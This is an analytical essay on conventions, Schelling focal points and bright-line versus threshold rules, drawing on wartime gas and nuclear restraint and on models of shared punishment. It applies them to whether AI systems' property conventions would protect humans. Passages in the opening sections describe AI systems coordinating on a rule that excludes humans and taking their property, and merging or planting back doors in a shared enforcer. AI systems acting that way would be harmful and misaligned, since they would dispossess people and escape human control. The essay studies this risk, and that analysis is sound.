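# Bright-line rules and the cost of excluding a group from a convention

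## Conventions, bright-line rules and the question of who is covered

Suppose that many AI systems come to own property and trade with one another, and that they keep the peace among themselves by a rule against theft. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether that rule would also protect humans. In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last revised in January 2026, Guive argues that it would, because AI systems that robbed humans would have to fear that others would rob them next. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it would not. It says AI systems could consistently respect each other's property and take what humans own, much as a farmer who collects eggs from his hens does not look like a thief to his neighbours.

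Both answers treat the rule as a convention rather than an order from above. A court can order a weaker party to give back what it took. But if the AI systems together are stronger than any court, the rule holds only as long as each of them expects the others to keep it.

### How a convention holds

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates the underlying problem with two people, A and B, who want to have dinner together. They can go to Luigi's or Fabio's and do not care which. Each values meeting at 1 and missing the other at 0. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

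| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks that B will go to Luigi's with probability *q*, then going to Luigi's is worth *q* to A and going to Fabio's is worth 1 − *q*. A should choose Luigi's whenever *q* is above one half, and B reasons in the same way. Meeting at either restaurant is a stable outcome, since neither person gains by going elsewhere alone, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one restaurant to the other. But if the two have met at Luigi's every Friday for a year, *q* is close to 1 for both and the habit sustains itself. Driving on the right works like this. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book revived the study of conventions, built his definition on such cases. In his definition, everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone would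 have wanted to follow a different rule if nearly all the others had followed that one.

Property is a harder case, because an owner and a would-be taker want the same thing. David Hume nevertheless argued in the eighteenth century that respect for possessions is a convention, and game theorists have since modelled the idea with numerical payoffs. Suppose two parties want an item worth 2, and each can insist on having it or give way. If one insists and the other gives way, they get 2 and 0. If both give way, they share the item and get 1 each. If both insist, they fight and get −1 each. If they follow the rule that whoever already holds the item insists and the other gives way, an outsider who breaks the rule gets −1 instead of 0, and a holder who breaks it gets 1 instead of 2, so neither has a reason to break it.

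This result depends entirely on how much harm a fight does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the game, each fighter ends up with one half, and the rule would fail because an outsider would do better to fight for a half than to give way for nothing. When only two parties are involved, possession is respected only if the holder can make fighting worse for the outsider than giving way. A human facing a much stronger AI system might not be able to do that. Weak owners depend on third parties to punish the taker, but few third parties will want to confront a strong thief alone. They therefore need to coordinate, since each will join only if it expects enough others to join. Whether humans are safe under the AI systems' rule depends largely on whether other AI systems would join in punishing a theft from a human, and whether each would expect the others to.

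Since more than one convention can usually hold, the parties need some way to settle on one. Often they follow a focal point, the solution they expect each other to pick because it stands out. It is also called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) asked a few dozen people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. He called the sample unscientific and thought its location in New Haven, Connecticut, might have influenced the choice of station. What stands out depends on who the parties are and what they know about each other.

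An option stands out more when it is the only one of its kind. In one of Schelling's puzzles, players had to find each other on a map with a single house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

Focal points can hold even when they favour some parties over others. Schelling assigned three players the letters A, B and C, and had each write down the three letters in any order without talking to the others. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first won $3, the next $2 and the last $1; if they differed, nobody won anything. Alphabetical order gives C the least, yet 14 of the 16 people who played C wrote it down, along with 9 of 12 who played A and 10 of 12 who played B. At those rates, more than half of possible trios would have matched, against one in 36 if everyone had chosen at random.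 C accepted the smallest share because the alternative was nothing. But A and B also needed C's agreement to be paid at all, whereas AI systems might not need the agreement of humans.

### Bright lines and thresholds

A bright-line rule depends on a yes-or-no fact. "No dogs in the restaurant" is a bright-line rule because a dog is either there or not. A threshold rule, such as a speed limit, depends on a point along a scale. Lane et al. (2023), who study how laws and social norms influence each other, also list drink-drive limits and ages of consent as threshold rules.

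Lawyers use the term "bright-line rule" more widely. USLegal's *Bright-Line-Rule Law and Legal Definition* gives the example of American statutory rape laws, under which only the ages of the two people matter. Such a law is a bright line in that it spares a judge from weighing many factors. But age is a scale, and for the study of conventions an age limit belongs with the threshold rules, because the people who enforce a convention need to know whether someone broke it and whether others think so too. Two bystanders will seldom disagree over whether an animal is a dog, but they may well disagree over whether a car passing at about 50 kilometres an hour broke a limit of exactly 50, and neither can be sure what the other concluded.

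Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018), in *Why norms are categorical*, draw the same distinction in the conduct of war, using "categorical" for what lawyers call a bright line. Governments have a norm against chemical weapons, however few people an attack kills. They have no comparable norm for sanctioning a ruler who has killed, say, more than 1 percent of the population, although people presumably care about the number of deaths. Schelling had earlier made a related point about gas, that "none" is easier to agree on than "some".

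### When may the act be done, and to whom?

Parties can weaken a rule in two ways. First, they can add a conduct exception, a clause that permits an otherwise forbidden act in stated circumstances. For example, a rule against expropriation (taking an owner's property without consent or compensation) might allow the expropriation of grain during a famine. States do something similar when they forbid the taking of territory by force but allow force in self-defence. Second, parties can add a carve-out, a clause or practice that removes a group from the rule's protection while the rule still protects everyone else. For example, the rule against expropriation might protect all owners except foreigners.

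The two clauses put different people at risk. Any farmer may be holding grain when a famine comes, so every farmer has some reason to worry about the famine clause and to argue over what counts as a famine. Citizens have much less reason to worry about the clause on foreigners, because it affects them only if somebody later moves the membership line, the test that decides whom a convention protects. An AI system considering a carve-out for humans would be in the citizens' position, and much of the dispute between Guive and his opponents is about how confident the system could be that the line would not move.

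Every rule of this kind therefore contains two tests, one for the act and one for the victim, and either can be bright while the other is vague. A ban on torturing any human being is bright on both counts. If the ban gives way whenever torture would prevent more suffering than it inflicts, a case Hoffman and colleagues discuss, the test for the victim stays clear but the test for the act becomes a matter of degree. A ban on torturing any sufficiently intelligent creature is clear about the act but vague about the victim, since a clever chimpanzee may outdo a young child. Human rights follow species membership, and they cover an adult in a coma who can neither bargain nor punish anybody. So a convention can protect those who contribute nothing to enforcing it, but here the enforcers belong to the same species as the patient, and humans could not count on that if the enforcers were AI systems.

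Bright lines about who is covered can exclude people as well as protect them. In the American South under segregation, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, the norm that black passengers give up their seats to white ones depended on a supposedly sharp racial category, which the "one drop" rule defined by any African ancestry, rather than on whose skin was darker. The clarity of the line made the discrimination easier to enforce. A rule's simplicity is therefore not enough by itself to justify the claim that it would include humans. "Do not expropriate AI systems" is about as simple as "do not expropriate anyone", so anyone arguing that humans would be safe has to show why AI systems would settle on the wider rule.

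### Three places to draw the line

The widest line under discussion would protect all legal persons, meaning anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted 'Legal Personality'?* (2025) quotes the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, as saying that a legal person can usually own property, acquire rights and owe obligations, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The Commission adds that different kinds of legal person can have different sets of these rights, and that which entities count as legal persons can change over time. A legislature could therefore allow AI systems to own property while withholding other rights.

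AI systems had none of these rights when the Law Commission published *AI and the Law* (2025). According to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the commissioners trace many of the legal problems that AI raises partly to its lack of legal personality. *AI and the Law* discusses granting AI some form of legal personality, which the commissioners call potentially radical, but proposes no specific reform. Present law already covers humans and their companies, so a line drawn around all legal persons, including any AI systems granted that status, would extend the law to new owners.

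A narrower line would protect only agents able to bargain, keep agreements and defend their interests as well as the strongest parties can. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that humans would fall short on all three. Two AI systems might inspect each other's minds to check that a promise is honest, or jointly build a third system that both trust. Humans could do neither, and they could not tell a trustworthy design from one meant to cheat them. But ability comes in degrees, so the line might exclude weaker AI systems as well as humans.

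The remaining candidate is a line around AI systems alone, which would protect every AI system, however feeble, and exclude every human, however able. Guive names both narrower lines as alternatives to the existing property system, and accepts that his argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by moving to one of them.

### One AI system or many

None of these lines matters unless several AI systems need a convention. If one system dominates all the others, or if they all merge into one, that system has nobody to coordinate with and nobody whose reaction it must fear. Guive concedes this. A developer can copy an AI system as often as it likes, but a convention needs at least two parties with different ends. *If Anyone Builds It* treats any number of copies as one system if they all work toward the same end and do not seriously compete.

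It is unclear whether to expect one AI system or many. If Anyone Builds It calls the question "a hard call" but considers a single system plausible. One system might make a breakthrough and use its lead to shut out competitors, or several might build a joint successor or fuse their minds to avoid losses from competing. Guive expects many systems. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster, at 5 to 10 percent, partly because the supply of chips would stay fixed while it happened. This is a personal estimate, and he describes the data behind such forecasts as extremely noisy. He also doubts that separate systems would act as one, since even rational parties may hide what they know or be unable to commit to future actions. A jointly built system to enforce their agreements might help, but one of the builders could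 plant a back door in it. If AI systems solved that problem completely and handed their affairs to an enforcer they all trusted, humans would be dealing with a single agent.

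## Schelling on why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

War was one of Schelling's main examples of how parties find a focal point when they cannot negotiate. Two enemies may both prefer a war without gas, but they can hardly meet to draft terms, so each has to guess which limit the other will observe. If one army thinks gas is allowed against soldiers and the other thinks it is banned entirely, the first gas shell looks like a breach, and they may lose the chance to agree on any limit.

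"No gas" is the natural guess because there is only one way to use no gas. Schelling pointed out that "some gas" leaves open how much, where and under what circumstances. The two sides might allow it only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning. He accepted that some of these limits made sense and that many might have been fairer between the two sides, but neither side had any reason to expect the other to choose the same one.

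Schelling tried the idea out with a map game. Without consulting each other, two players commanding opposing forces each had to draw the line their troops would occupy. The armies would fight if the lines overlapped or left much ground empty. On one side, 14 of the 22 players drew their line exactly along the river. Across both sides, the 15 players who avoided the river drew 14 different lines. The map had only one river but several roads, which might otherwise have served just as well as boundaries.

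Schelling concluded that a limit reached without full negotiation has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. He also concluded that the parties may have to accept a limit that favours one of them, or inconveniences both, because it is the only one they can both find.

Parties who can talk have less need to guess, and AI systems could presumably exchange drafts of a rule. Schelling thought conspicuous solutions would still attract such parties, though less strongly. Governments discussing how to share the costs of UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, considered many formulas and settled on a flat 1 percent of gross national product. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he added that open negotiation suffers from having too many places to compromise.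 A standard-form contract helps people buy a house because it leaves them less to argue about.

### Why it is hard to stop after giving ground

Suppose two parties are dividing a sum of money, and each would accept many splits rather than get nothing. Each knows the other would concede a little more if pressed, so neither can defend a share just by insisting on it. In Schelling's account, they settle where one of them can ask, "If not here, where?" A party that has been demanding 60 percent can drop to 50 and hold out there. If it drops to 49, the other side will expect it to keep sliding, because 49 is no easier to defend than 48. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* gives the example of someone who demands 52.3 percent of a pie and would be expected to explain what was wrong with 51 or 55.

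Armies face the same problem. Troops who fall back to a river can expect the enemy to believe they will make a stand there. If they retreat past it, they have no obvious place to stop, and the enemy has reason to keep pushing. The river also helps the advancing side, which can advance to it without seeming to want the whole country.

This gives a party a reason to refuse even a sensible exception. If a government renounces gas and then uses it on a single bunker, it gains only that bunker, and its enemy can no longer tell where the government will stop.

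But the argument supports holding a line only if there is no other conspicuous line to fall back to. In the Korean War, both the thirty-eighth parallel and the narrow "waist" of the peninsula were conspicuous lines. Schelling observed that either army could move to the waist without signalling that it meant to go further. Strong parties that want to exclude a weaker group may also find a second bright line. "All AI systems" is about as easy to recognise as "all legal persons", so a move from one to the other need not make anyone expect further moves. The argument is stronger against a rule that protects only sufficiently able owners, since the required level of ability could always rise a little.

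In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling applied similar reasoning to who is covered. A country can call its homeland inviolate only if everyone knows what counts as the homeland. Protectorates, outlying territories and grades of citizenship make some places more "homeland" than others, and an enemy may wonder which of them the country would fight for.

### Gas in the Second World War

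By mid-1945 the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany about 70,000 and Britain about 40,000, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985). None of the three used gas against another's armies. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed its use, although the U.S. Senate had not ratified the treaty by the time of the war. Schelling saw the treaty as a ready-made agreement that each side could choose to keep, knowing that the other would use gas if it broke the agreement. He did not think the treaty explained the restraint by itself.

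The Allies made that threat openly and extended it to attacks on their partners. The Museum of Tolerance's *Pressing at the Limits* recounts that in May 1942 Winston Churchill promised to treat gas used against Russia exactly as if Germany had used it against Britain. A month later, in his *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942), Roosevelt said the United States would regard continued Japanese gas attacks on China as attacks on itself and would retaliate in full.

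Roosevelt did not carry out the threat. He kept receiving reports of scattered gas attacks in China, which he and his advisers attributed to local commanders rather than a new Japanese policy, and he responded with warnings. Petitioners also asked him to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped gassing Europe's Jews. The petitions went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who decided that the matter was not theirs to consider. So the simple rule against using gas did not settle whom it protected, and in practice it worked best between armies that could retaliate with gas.

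Fear of retaliation influenced the Allied decisions not to use gas. In December 1943, after heavy American losses on the Pacific island of Tarawa, the head of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service pleaded for permission to use gas against Japan. The Army's planners refused because Germany might gas the troops due to land in France. In the summer of 1944 Churchill wanted to drench German cities with gas in return for the V-1 flying bombs. His military advisers talked him out of it, partly because they expected Germany to retaliate and partly because they doubted gas would be decisive. American admirals also thought gas less effective than high explosive. The simplicity of "no gas" helps explain why the enemies observed the same limit, but they had other reasons to keep to it.

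The rule came under more strain when one of those reasons disappeared. After heavy American losses on Iwo Jima in February and March 1945, General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, proposed using gas on the next island, Okinawa. He later said that the main obstacle was British fear of what Germany might do in its last weeks. Germany surrendered in May, and Japan had only 7,500 tons of gas and no control of the air. By the end of the month, Marshall was arguing for gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance. General Joseph Stilwell also wanted to use it in the invasion of Japan, but only on military targets. These were proposals for "some gas", the kind of limit that Schelling thought enemies could not agree on, but by then the United States had much less need of Japan's agreement.

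The National WWII Museum's *The Horribles* says that Marshall asked President Truman to approve gassing soldiers who held out in caves and bunkers, and that Truman refused, citing Roosevelt's policy. American Heritage says that Marshall apparently never took the plan to Truman. In either case, Roosevelt's policy gave opponents of the plan a definite rule to cite. Roosevelt had said in 1943 that the United States would under no circumstances use gas unless its enemies used it first, and Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, quoted that pledge against Marshall in June 1945. A pledge to use gas only when it was really needed would have helped Leahy little.

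The war ended before anyone could see how long the pledge would hold. According to American Heritage, Truman might have yielded if the fighting had lasted into the winter, and public support for using gas had climbed to nearly 40 percent. The gas case is therefore good evidence that a simple limit can hold between parties that can hurt each other, but weaker evidence that it protects a party that can no longer retaliate.

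### Nuclear weapons, whatever their size

By 1960 engineers had made nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and some strategists argued that these were just another form of artillery. Schelling replied that nuclear weapons were different because of a shared expectation that nobody would use them, and that this expectation did not depend on the size of the explosion. A border works in the same way. The land on both sides may look exactly alike, yet governments treat sending troops across it as a serious step because each expects the other to.

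Schelling could see no limit short of a complete ban that would stand out. If ten nuclear weapons were acceptable, he asked in *Arms and Influence*, why not eleven, or twenty, or a hundred? If armies could use them only against troops in the field, how close to a village could one fall? In *The Strategy of Conflict* he proposed a test in which several people would each write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize if all their answers matched. They could choose no limit, a complete ban or anything in between, however detailed. Schelling predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would find others with the same answer, and that the rest would find few or none. He did not report running the test or claim that it would prove which limits could survive in a real war.

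Schelling thought the inhibition against using nuclear weapons might disappear the first time someone used one in a limited war. Governments could also weaken it on purpose. He suggested that if the United States wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons, it could use nuclear explosives to move earth on construction projects, so that people got used to them. Talks on a test ban would strengthen the inhibition. Much of a bright line's strength comes from how the parties behave towards it.

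In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a mathematical certainty unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. When Schelling gave his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), six decades had passed without a nuclear attack. Israel did not use nuclear weapons in 1973, even though the Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal were a target with no civilians nearby. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. None of their opponents had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, although Egypt had Soviet backing. This record is more encouraging for weak parties than the gas case. The nuclear powers may have been reluctant to end a tradition that also protected them, may have worried about how other states would react, or may have had little to gain.

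### How small exceptions add up

A party can weaken a rule in small steps without openly breaking it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades back and forth, a little deeper each time, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No step is much worse than what they have just allowed. States do the same when they send a few soldiers across a border, call it a mistake if anyone objects, and treat it as a precedent if nobody does. Schelling called this "salami tactics" and noted that it works best where there is no sharp division between minor and major offences.

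Schelling himself once recommended a series of small steps. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026) describes a memo, which reached President Kennedy in July 1961 during the Berlin crisis, in which Schelling proposed using a few nuclear weapons to show resolve rather than to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, later said he had thought this unworkable because the Soviets might answer three American weapons with six, the United States would reply with twelve, and eventually somebody would decide to strike first with everything. Nitze's objection is close to Schelling's own question about ten weapons and eleven.

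Small steps can also change the party taking them. In "Schelling fences on slippery slopes" (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi would still be almost as peaceful as before and could give the money to charity, so he accepts. The offer is then repeated. Suppose that Gandhi is willing to become 5 percent less reluctant, but no more. He takes five pills, earns $5 million and plans to stop. But the man deciding about the sixth pill is only 95 percent as reluctant as the original Gandhi, and he is comfortable with 90 percent. The man at 90 percent is comfortable with 85, and so on until Gandhi is a murderer. The original Gandhi would have been horrified by this result, even though each choice seemed reasonable to the man making it.

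One solution is to refuse the first pill. Alexander suggests another, which he calls a Schelling fence. Gandhi swears in advance to take only five pills, and gives his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The number five doesn't stand out from four or six, but the limit holds because Gandhi set up the penalty before his values began to change. A threshold rule can therefore survive if the parties can bind themselves to it. AI systems might be better at this than states if they could check each other's commitments, but they would still need an enforcer they trust and cannot overpower.

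A convention can slide in a similar way when it excludes people. If a hundred owners agree to stop protecting the weakest five, the remaining 95 make the next decision without the owners who had the most to fear from exclusion.

### What a simple rule gets wrong

A bright-line rule forbids some harmless acts and permits some harmful ones. In 1965, news that South Vietnamese forces were using American-supplied nausea gas made headlines in the United States, and the defence secretary had to explain that the gas was harmless. Twenty years earlier, American troops had been free to burn Japanese soldiers with flamethrowers. Marshall argued that year that gas was no less humane than flamethrowers, and the comparison is hard to dismiss. The line was not always clear, either. Before the Normandy landings, the British Ministry of Defence warned that it was difficult to distinguish white phosphorus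 used for smoke, which was legal, from white phosphorus used against people, which might not be.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow examined this drawback in "Rules versus Standards" (1992). In his terms, lawmakers decide what a rule means before anyone acts, while a standard leaves much of that decision to a judge afterwards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard. A careful driver who does 60 on an empty road breaks the rule, while a reckless one who does 50 in fog does not. Kaplow argued that this mismatch arises because the rule is simple, not because it is a rule. Lawmakers could set a different limit for each kind of weather and traffic. Such a rule would be harder to draft and learn, but it might be worth the effort for something people do every day.

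Kaplow was writing about legal systems, where a legislature can impose a detailed rule and a court can interpret it. The parties to a convention have no legislature or court, so a detailed rule might fit their interests better and still be worse for them, because each would have to expect the others to read every clause the same way. Hoffman and colleagues' model of categorical norms is based on a related difficulty, joining a punishment when others may have judged the offence differently.

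### When somebody gains by moving the line

Schelling's games show that a focal point gets weaker when the parties want different things. When he asked people to name heads or tails and rewarded them only for matching, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people picked from that group would have matched about 75 percent of the time. He then changed the prizes so that A got $3 and B got $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. This time 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads, so a pair would match about 58 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent they would get by tossing coins.

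Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this more systematically in "The Power of Focal Points Is Limited" (2008). Their players chose between the labels X and Y without communicating, and earned money only if they matched. When a match paid everyone $5, about three quarters chose X, which implies a match rate of about 64 percent. When one player earned ten cents more for matching on X and the other earned ten cents more for matching on Y, the match rate fell to about 38 percent, worse than chance, because most players chose the label that favoured their partner. With a difference of $1 or $5, most players chose the label that favoured themselves, and the match rate was just under half.

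These results count against the claim that a rule will hold just because it is conspicuous, but they do not show that every focal point is this fragile. The players had only two options, so the alternative to X was as easy to find as X, whereas the alternatives to "no gas" are many possible limits on its use. The players also lacked the history that makes a convention like nuclear non-use so hard to ignore. The experiments most resemble a dispute between two bright lines, such as one around all legal persons and one around AI systems alone, where some parties expect to do better under the first and others under the second.

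Stronger parties can also choose the focal point. The 1 percent formula for UNRRA was the simplest on offer and also the one the United States preferred. In another of Schelling's games, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without communicating, and most of them split it $10 to $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most players switched to an equal split. He advised negotiators who dislike the obvious outcome to find several definitions for every term and add enough detail to obscure that outcome. A party that wanted to narrow a rule protecting all legal persons could start by arguing about who counts as a person.

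## Why shared punishment fails near a threshold

Schelling explained how two enemies can find the same limit. If one of them crosses it, other parties may have to decide whether to punish, and they too must guess what the others will do. Hoffman and colleagues modelled that problem in their 2018 draft. Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues revised the model in a later preprint, *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, and added experiments. In the draft's main example, the United States and France each consider sanctions against Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Neither wants to act alone, and each has only its own estimate of what he has done.

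### How sure a witness has to be

In the model, two witnesses to an offence decide at the same moment, without consulting each other, whether to punish. A witness gets *a* if both punish, *b* if she punishes alone, *c* if only the other punishes, and *d* if neither does. Because *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*, each witness does best by doing what the other does. The table gives one witness's payoffs in an example from the draft.

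| | The other punishes | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **She punishes** | *a* = 4 | *b* = 0 |
| **She abstains** | *c* = 2 | *d* = 4 |

Suppose she thinks the other will punish with probability *x*. Punishing is then worth *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b* to her, and abstaining is worth *xc* + (1 − *x*)*d*. Punishing is the better choice whenever *x* is above

*p* = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*)

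*p* is how sure she has to be that the other will punish before she will punish too. In the table, she loses 4 if she punishes when the other abstains, and 2 if she abstains when the other punishes, so *p* is 4/6, or about 0.67. The more dangerous it is to punish alone, the higher *p* gets. If a lone punisher could expect retaliation to lower her payoff from 0 to −16, *p* would be 0.91. Anyone thinking of confronting a powerful thief is likely to face that kind of risk.

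### How a threshold unravels

Suppose the two governments want to punish any ruler who kills more than 1,000 protesters. Each makes its own estimate of the death toll, which may be up to 100 too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. Before making their estimates, neither had any reason to expect one death toll rather than another. A government that estimates 1,150 deaths can be 97 percent sure that the other's estimate is also above 1,000, so it will punish.

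A government that estimates exactly 1,000 cannot tell whether the other's estimate is higher or lower than its own, so it has to put the chance that the other will punish at one half. With the payoffs in the table, punishing is then worth 2 (half of 4 plus half of 0) and abstaining is worth 3 (half of 2 plus half of 4), so it abstains.

The same is true a little above the line. By the preprint's formula, a government needs an estimate of about 1,037 before it can be 67 percent sure that the other's is above 1,000. The other government knows this too, so it will also hold back below 1,037. But a government with an estimate of 1,037 then has only an even chance that the other's is higher, so it will wait for an estimate of 1,073 before it acts. The next step is 1,110. Hoffman and colleagues prove that when *p* is above one half, this process continues until neither witness punishes, except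 perhaps at the top of the scale.

When *p* is below one half, the threshold moves down instead. If punishing alone is worth 2 and abstaining while the other government punishes is worth 0, *p* falls to 0.33. A government with an estimate just under 1,000 will then punish to avoid being the only one to abstain, and the threshold drops until both governments punish even the smallest offences. The threshold stays fixed only if *p* is exactly one half.

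Better estimates do not solve the problem. If the largest possible error were 10 deaths instead of 100, each step would be less than 4 deaths, but a government right at the line would still put the chance at one half. The slide would take about ten times as many steps, though, so an accurately measured threshold might last a long time. Agreeing to consider only whether the toll was above or below 1,000 would not make the rule work either, because each government would still know its own estimate and would hesitate if that estimate was close to the line.

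Adding more witnesses makes little difference. In the draft's version with many witnesses, one who is exactly at the threshold should consider every possible number of other punishers equally likely. If there are ten witnesses and she needs at least seven others to join her, she should see a three in ten chance of that happening. Allowing milder and harsher punishments does not make a threshold work either. If each witness wants to match the severity the other chooses, punishment in the model can at most rise steadily with the harm, without a sudden jump at a cut-off.

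### Why a yes-or-no signal holds

Now suppose the rule is against using gas. Each government sends inspectors, who either find chemical residue or do not. In the draft's example, the ruler used gas in 20 percent of cases, and each government is wrong 5 percent of the time.

Out of 10,000 such cases, gas was used in 2,000. One government's inspectors would detect it in 1,900 of these and wrongly report it in 400 of the other 8,000, for a total of 2,300 positive findings. The other government's inspectors would also find gas in 1,825 of those 2,300 cases, or 79 percent. A government that finds gas will therefore punish if *p* is below 0.79. If it finds none, the chance that the other found some is only about 6 percent, so it will abstain if *p* is above 0.06. With the payoffs in the table, *p* is 0.67, so the rule holds.

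The inspectors make mistakes under this rule too, but whatever they find, neither government faces a 50 percent chance that the other will punish. Hoffman and colleagues use this to defend Barack Obama. Critics attacked him for considering force after Assad used chemical weapons, when Obama had done little about roughly 100,000 civilian deaths. They argue that other governments could join in enforcing a ban on chemical weapons, while a limit on civilian deaths would be much harder to enforce together. The ban would also prevent some deaths. They expect the same of price-fixing cartels, whose members can more easily enforce "sell only through De Beers" than "charge at least 20 percent above cost".

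A yes-or-no rule can still fail if false alarms are common compared with real violations. If the ruler used gas in only 1 percent of cases and the inspectors still erred 5 percent of the time, most positive findings would be false alarms. By the same formula, a government that found gas would be only about 19 percent sure that the other had found it too. The error rate would have to fall to around 0.1 percent to raise that figure to 91 percent. So a rule must be simple, and its violations must be easy to verify, especially if they are rare.

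### Coarse scales and simulated populations

Many scales lie between a yes-or-no and a continuous count. Suppose an offence has ten levels of severity, each of two witnesses may be wrong by one level in either direction, and the rule is to punish from level 5 up. If one witness sees level 5, there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw level 5 or higher. If she sees level 4, that chance is one third. The rule therefore holds for any *p* between 0.33 and 0.67.

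If the same scale is divided into 20 levels and errors can be up to two levels, the same share of the scale as before, the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. With 100 levels and errors of up to ten, it is about 0.48 to 0.52. So a threshold on a coarse scale can survive if the payoffs are right, but it becomes more fragile as the scale gets finer.

A threshold can unravel without anyone reasoning through the steps. Hoffman and colleagues simulated a population in which each player always punished, never punished, or punished only above some threshold. After every round, the rules that had earned more became more common, and 5 percent of players switched to a rule chosen at random. With a continuous scale and *p* at 0.67, the average threshold climbed until almost nobody punished, and an average over 500 runs showed the same pattern. With ten levels, a threshold survived at *p* = 0.67 but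 collapsed at *p* = 0.8.

The draft also considers offences whose severity follows a bell curve. One threshold can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither witness gains by departing from it. But its position depends on *p* and on how widely offences and estimates vary, not on how much harm anyone thinks is tolerable. Even this threshold did not last in the simulation, because small departures from it grew.

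### Do people punish this way?

A simpler explanation for bright-line rules is that yes-or-no facts are easier to notice, remember and describe. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays some part but doubt that it is the full explanation, since governments deciding whether to go to war can presumably handle a number. They also predict that people will rely on categories more when punishment has to be shared than when they are deciding for themselves, which does not follow from the simpler explanation.

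Yoeli and colleagues tested whether people's judgments follow categories by giving five invented stories to 501 people in the United States and Canada. In one story, state police execute between one and ten peaceful protest leaders, and the country's allies consider sanctions. A control version has only unfounded rumours of killings. Compared with the control, a single execution raised the average rating of moral wrongness by 1.38, apparently in standard deviations. The rating hardly changed with each additional execution. Participants also expected the government to be more likely to kill again if its allies did nothing, and the number it had already killed had no detectable effect on that expectation.

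The pattern was similar for a student who shoplifted an item worth between $2 and $20, although her theft seemed slightly worse as the value rose. Size mattered somewhat more when one country invaded another's island, which had between 1,000 and 10,000 residents. Support for defending the island rose by 0.04 for each additional thousand residents, or about 0.36 over the whole range, but it was 1.06 higher for the smallest invasion than for a control story in which the country landed troops on an island it already owned.

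These results fit the model, but they do not test how it works. Each participant saw only one version of each story, so nobody compared one execution with ten, and people may find it hard to judge a number in isolation. The stories also gave the witnesses no uncertainty to worry about, and the protest story even called the evidence "incontrovertible".

A second experiment, with 578 participants, involved real money. A player chose between a fair die and one that made another person lose money on five of its six faces. The possible loss was either 25 or 50 cents. Some participants could pay to punish a player whose choice affected a stranger. Others faced the player themselves and could pay to leave the game. When the die was unfair, doubling the possible loss had a larger effect on what people paid to leave than on what they paid to punish (p = 0.025). Both groups paid more when the player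 had chosen the unfair die, so the punishers did take the player's choice into account.

However, the people paying to leave were protecting their own money, so they had an obvious reason to care about the amount. The punishers also acted alone, so they had nobody to coordinate with. The experiment therefore supports the model only if people bring habits from shared punishment into situations where they punish alone. Hoffman and colleagues think such habits carry over, but a better test would vary whether a punisher needs others to join in and keep everything else the same.

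### When threshold rules survive

Threshold rules can work if everyone sees the same measurement. Hoffman and colleagues imagine a rule among Harvard students that they may wear flip-flops only when the large digital thermometer overlooking Harvard Square shows at least 95 degrees Fahrenheit. A student who sees 95 knows that everyone else sees 95. The rule would work just as well if the thermometer were wrong, as long as nobody preferred a different one. An age limit can work in the same way if everyone accepts a birth certificate as proof.

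Witnesses with private estimates can get a similar result if they can commit to sharing them. For example, the United States and France could meet at the United Nations and compare all their figures on civilian deaths. But a government that wanted to avoid imposing sanctions would have a reason to withhold its highest estimates, so each government must be able to check that the other is keeping its commitment. Witnesses can also maintain a threshold if they can commit in advance to punish whenever their own estimate exceeds it.

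Coordination does not matter if one authority can enforce the rule alone. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency can sue a company whose emissions push pollution above a set level, whether or not another agency joins in. This is why speed limits and drink-drive limits can work well as laws even though they would be hard to maintain as conventions.

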